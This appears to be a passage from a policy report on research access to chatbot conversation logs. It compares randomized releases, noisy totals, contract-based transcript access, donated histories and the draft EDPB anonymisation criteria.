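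Planted accounts would not weaken randomized response. The company labels each account and flips its edges independently, so adding accounts does not change what the release reveals about the target. This holds only if the company writes the list of labels in advance and does not let one user's conversations affect another's labels.

### Reading transcripts under contract

Someone has to read the conversation to find out what a chatbot said in one serious case, or how it responded as a user became more distressed. A company can let a few approved researchers read conversations on its own computers, under a contract that forbids copying the text or identifying users.

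Karwa and colleagues report that Add Health, a long-running American study of adolescents, lets researchers keep its restricted data about individuals on a networked server, subject to a review every three years. The rules are stricter for data on who had romantic relationships with whom. Only one researcher at a time can have these data, on a computer cut off from all networks, and the study reviews the arrangement every year.

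Chatbot transcripts can reveal at least as much, so similar rules seem reasonable. The company could also let researchers run programs in a data clean room, a secure system that releases only approved results. Nicholas lists clean rooms among the technologies that might make direct access safer, but warns that such safeguards may not reduce the privacy risks enough to justify direct access.

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used restricted access without relying on a chatbot company. A data provider, Measure Protocol, paid people who chose to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories. Only authorized researchers could use the conversations, on secure systems and with direct identifiers removed. They used the raw text for labelling and checking, did most of the later analysis on the labels, and published only aggregate results. This arrangement let them check classifiers against the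 conversations, which the groups in Anthropic's pilot could not do.

A contract limits the number of people who see the data and gives the company a way to punish misuse, but the data are just as revealing to those who see them. If a company shared transcripts from a random sample of users, most of those users would not know that a stranger had read their conversations. Companies should therefore reserve access under contract for questions that can't be answered without the text, and give researchers only the relevant conversations.

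### Donated histories

Users can also give their own histories to researchers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes the donated collection that the earlier examples of heavy use came from. Donors exported their histories from ChatGPT, and a program on their devices removed names and contact details before upload.

Donation provides complete histories of the same people over time, which is what a randomized release lacks most. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified donated conversations by whether users asked for information, delegated a task or expressed themselves. The share of expressive conversations rose between donors' first three active months and their last three, by 9.6 percentage points in Pakistan, 16.2 in Brazil, and amounts between those two in India and Nigeria.

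The classifier often overcounted this category. In a check of 194 conversations, a person agreed with only 35% of its "expressing" labels. The rise could still be real if the mistakes were equally common throughout, but its size is uncertain. Because the researchers had the text, they could measure the overcounting and read the conversations behind the trend.

Asking for consent lets users decide whether to share their logs, but it can also skew the sample. Two thirds of the donors were men, and all of them did paid online tasks. People who ask about the most sensitive subjects may be the least willing to share, and Fang and colleagues also found this reluctance. Researchers can use donated logs to study how a pattern develops among donors, but not to estimate how common it is among all users. Donors also cannot consent for the relatives and colleagues they write about.

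Nicholas recommends that companies give users a built-in option to share their data with researchers. This would make it easier for less technical users to take part, but participants would still be volunteers.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella decided against publishing the text of the donated conversations, because years of personal history could identify someone even without a name. Academics can apply for part of it under an agreement that forbids re-identification, redistribution and commercial use. Anyone can download the labels for each conversation, along with the donor's age, gender and country. These could also expose a donor. The collection includes only 50 women from Pakistan, so someone who knew that a particular woman had taken part might use her age to find the labels for her conversations. Grouping ages or randomizing the sensitive labels would reduce that risk.

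### Exploring noisy data before seeing the original

A company can offer more than one form of access. As Karwa and colleagues advise, it could release noisy data for researchers to explore before they seek the original, which can take years to obtain.

Researchers could use a randomized release of chatbot logs to write their analysis code and to check whether a common label occurs often enough to study. They could then submit the code for the company to run on the true data. The company would publish the result with central noise and count the ε of both steps toward the total privacy loss.

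A randomized release would have given the groups in Anthropic's pilot a better idea than WildChat of what Claude users discuss. It would not have helped them find badly worded questions, because it would have contained no text. WildChat or donated conversations would still be better for that.

Releasing randomized logs for exploration causes some privacy loss even if researchers never apply for the original logs, and the company cannot reverse that loss by withdrawing a public release. If researchers only need data to test their code, the company can invent some without using real accounts. A randomized release is worth its privacy loss only if many groups will use it or if researchers need real patterns to decide what to study.

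### The European draft criteria for anonymous data

Whether a company can publish a randomized graph in Europe depends partly on whether the graph legally counts as anonymous, because the EU's main privacy law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted draft guidance on anonymisation on 7 July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

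The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out three criteria, which Anthropic also used in its threat model. Data can count as anonymous if they meet all three. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but deciding that requires further analysis.

**No record isolation** means that the data contain no combination of values unique to one person. A randomized graph of 10,000 accounts and 200 labels would almost certainly fail to meet this criterion. At ε = 3, the average row shows about 13 labels, and any two rows are very unlikely to match exactly. Noise makes this worse because accounts with no labels are identical in the true data, but nearly all of them receive different sets of false labels in the release.

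**No linkage** means nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere. The EDPB warns that noisy data may leak information unexpectedly and that it is hard to know when errors are large enough to prevent matching. At ε = 3, someone who knows a few of a colleague's rarer labels can often find the right row, so the release would probably fail this test if people with such knowledge could obtain it. At ε = 1, many other rows would match too, and whether the release passed would depend on how much more an attacker knew.

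**No inference** means that nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual. Conclusions that come from general knowledge or population patterns do not count. To test this, the EDPB suggests removing the person's records from a copy of the data and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. Differential privacy makes a similar comparison, but edge privacy removes only one edge, while this test removes everything that relates to the person. In the earlier example of the husband who drinks, that could include his wife's records, because information can relate to someone other than the account holder.

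Under the EDPB's test, an attacker's method succeeds if it gives enough confidence to treat someone differently, even if the attacker is not certain and the method works for only one person in the dataset. A guess does not count if the attacker cannot tell which of many guesses is right. At ε = 3, a released self-harm edge on a random account is probably false, so it may not give enough confidence. But an attacker who had found a person's row could confidently infer whether that person has a label that half the accounts have.

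A public release with one row per account would therefore be hard to defend as anonymous at ε = 3. The case for anonymity is better at ε = 1, but strong links between labels or accounts could still defeat it. Protecting 99% of users would not be enough either, because the EDPB treats a mixed dataset as personal data unless the company handles the anonymous and personal parts separately.

Noisy totals have a better chance because they contain no individual records to isolate, and user-level noise limits what the full set of totals reveals about any one account. The company would still have to check for linked accounts and for anything else it had published from the same data.

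Whether a graph is anonymous can also depend on who receives it. It might be anonymous for a research institute that has no means of identifying anyone, but not for the company, which keeps the true records and can match them to the graph. A contract alone cannot make the graph anonymous for the institute. The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban on identifying people as a legal prohibition and says that such a ban should only complement technical measures.

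The company processes personal data to produce the release, so it needs a legal basis and has to tell users, even if the result is anonymous. It should not call the release "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people remain identifiable. These rules are still in draft, and regulators could judge a particular release differently.

### Which access suits which question

| What researchers need | What to try first | Main drawback |
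|---|---|---|
| How common a known behaviour is, including a rare one | Noisy totals | The company chooses the labels and runs the count |
| How often two known labels occur together | Noisy totals for pairs | A cap on labels distorts results for heavy users |
| Many analyses of common labels that nobody can specify in advance | A large randomized release | Much larger errors, and rows that people may recognize |
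| Uses of chatbots that nobody expected | Summaries of grouped conversations | Informal safeguards can fail, and formal noise can remove rare topics |
| Whether a known group of accounts is closely connected | Restricted access to the original graph | Few researchers can check the result |
| How one person's use changes over months | Donated histories | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| What a chatbot said in one serious case | Transcripts under contract | Someone reads private conversations |
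| Whether to apply for the original data | A randomized release, then restricted access | Both steps add to the privacy loss |
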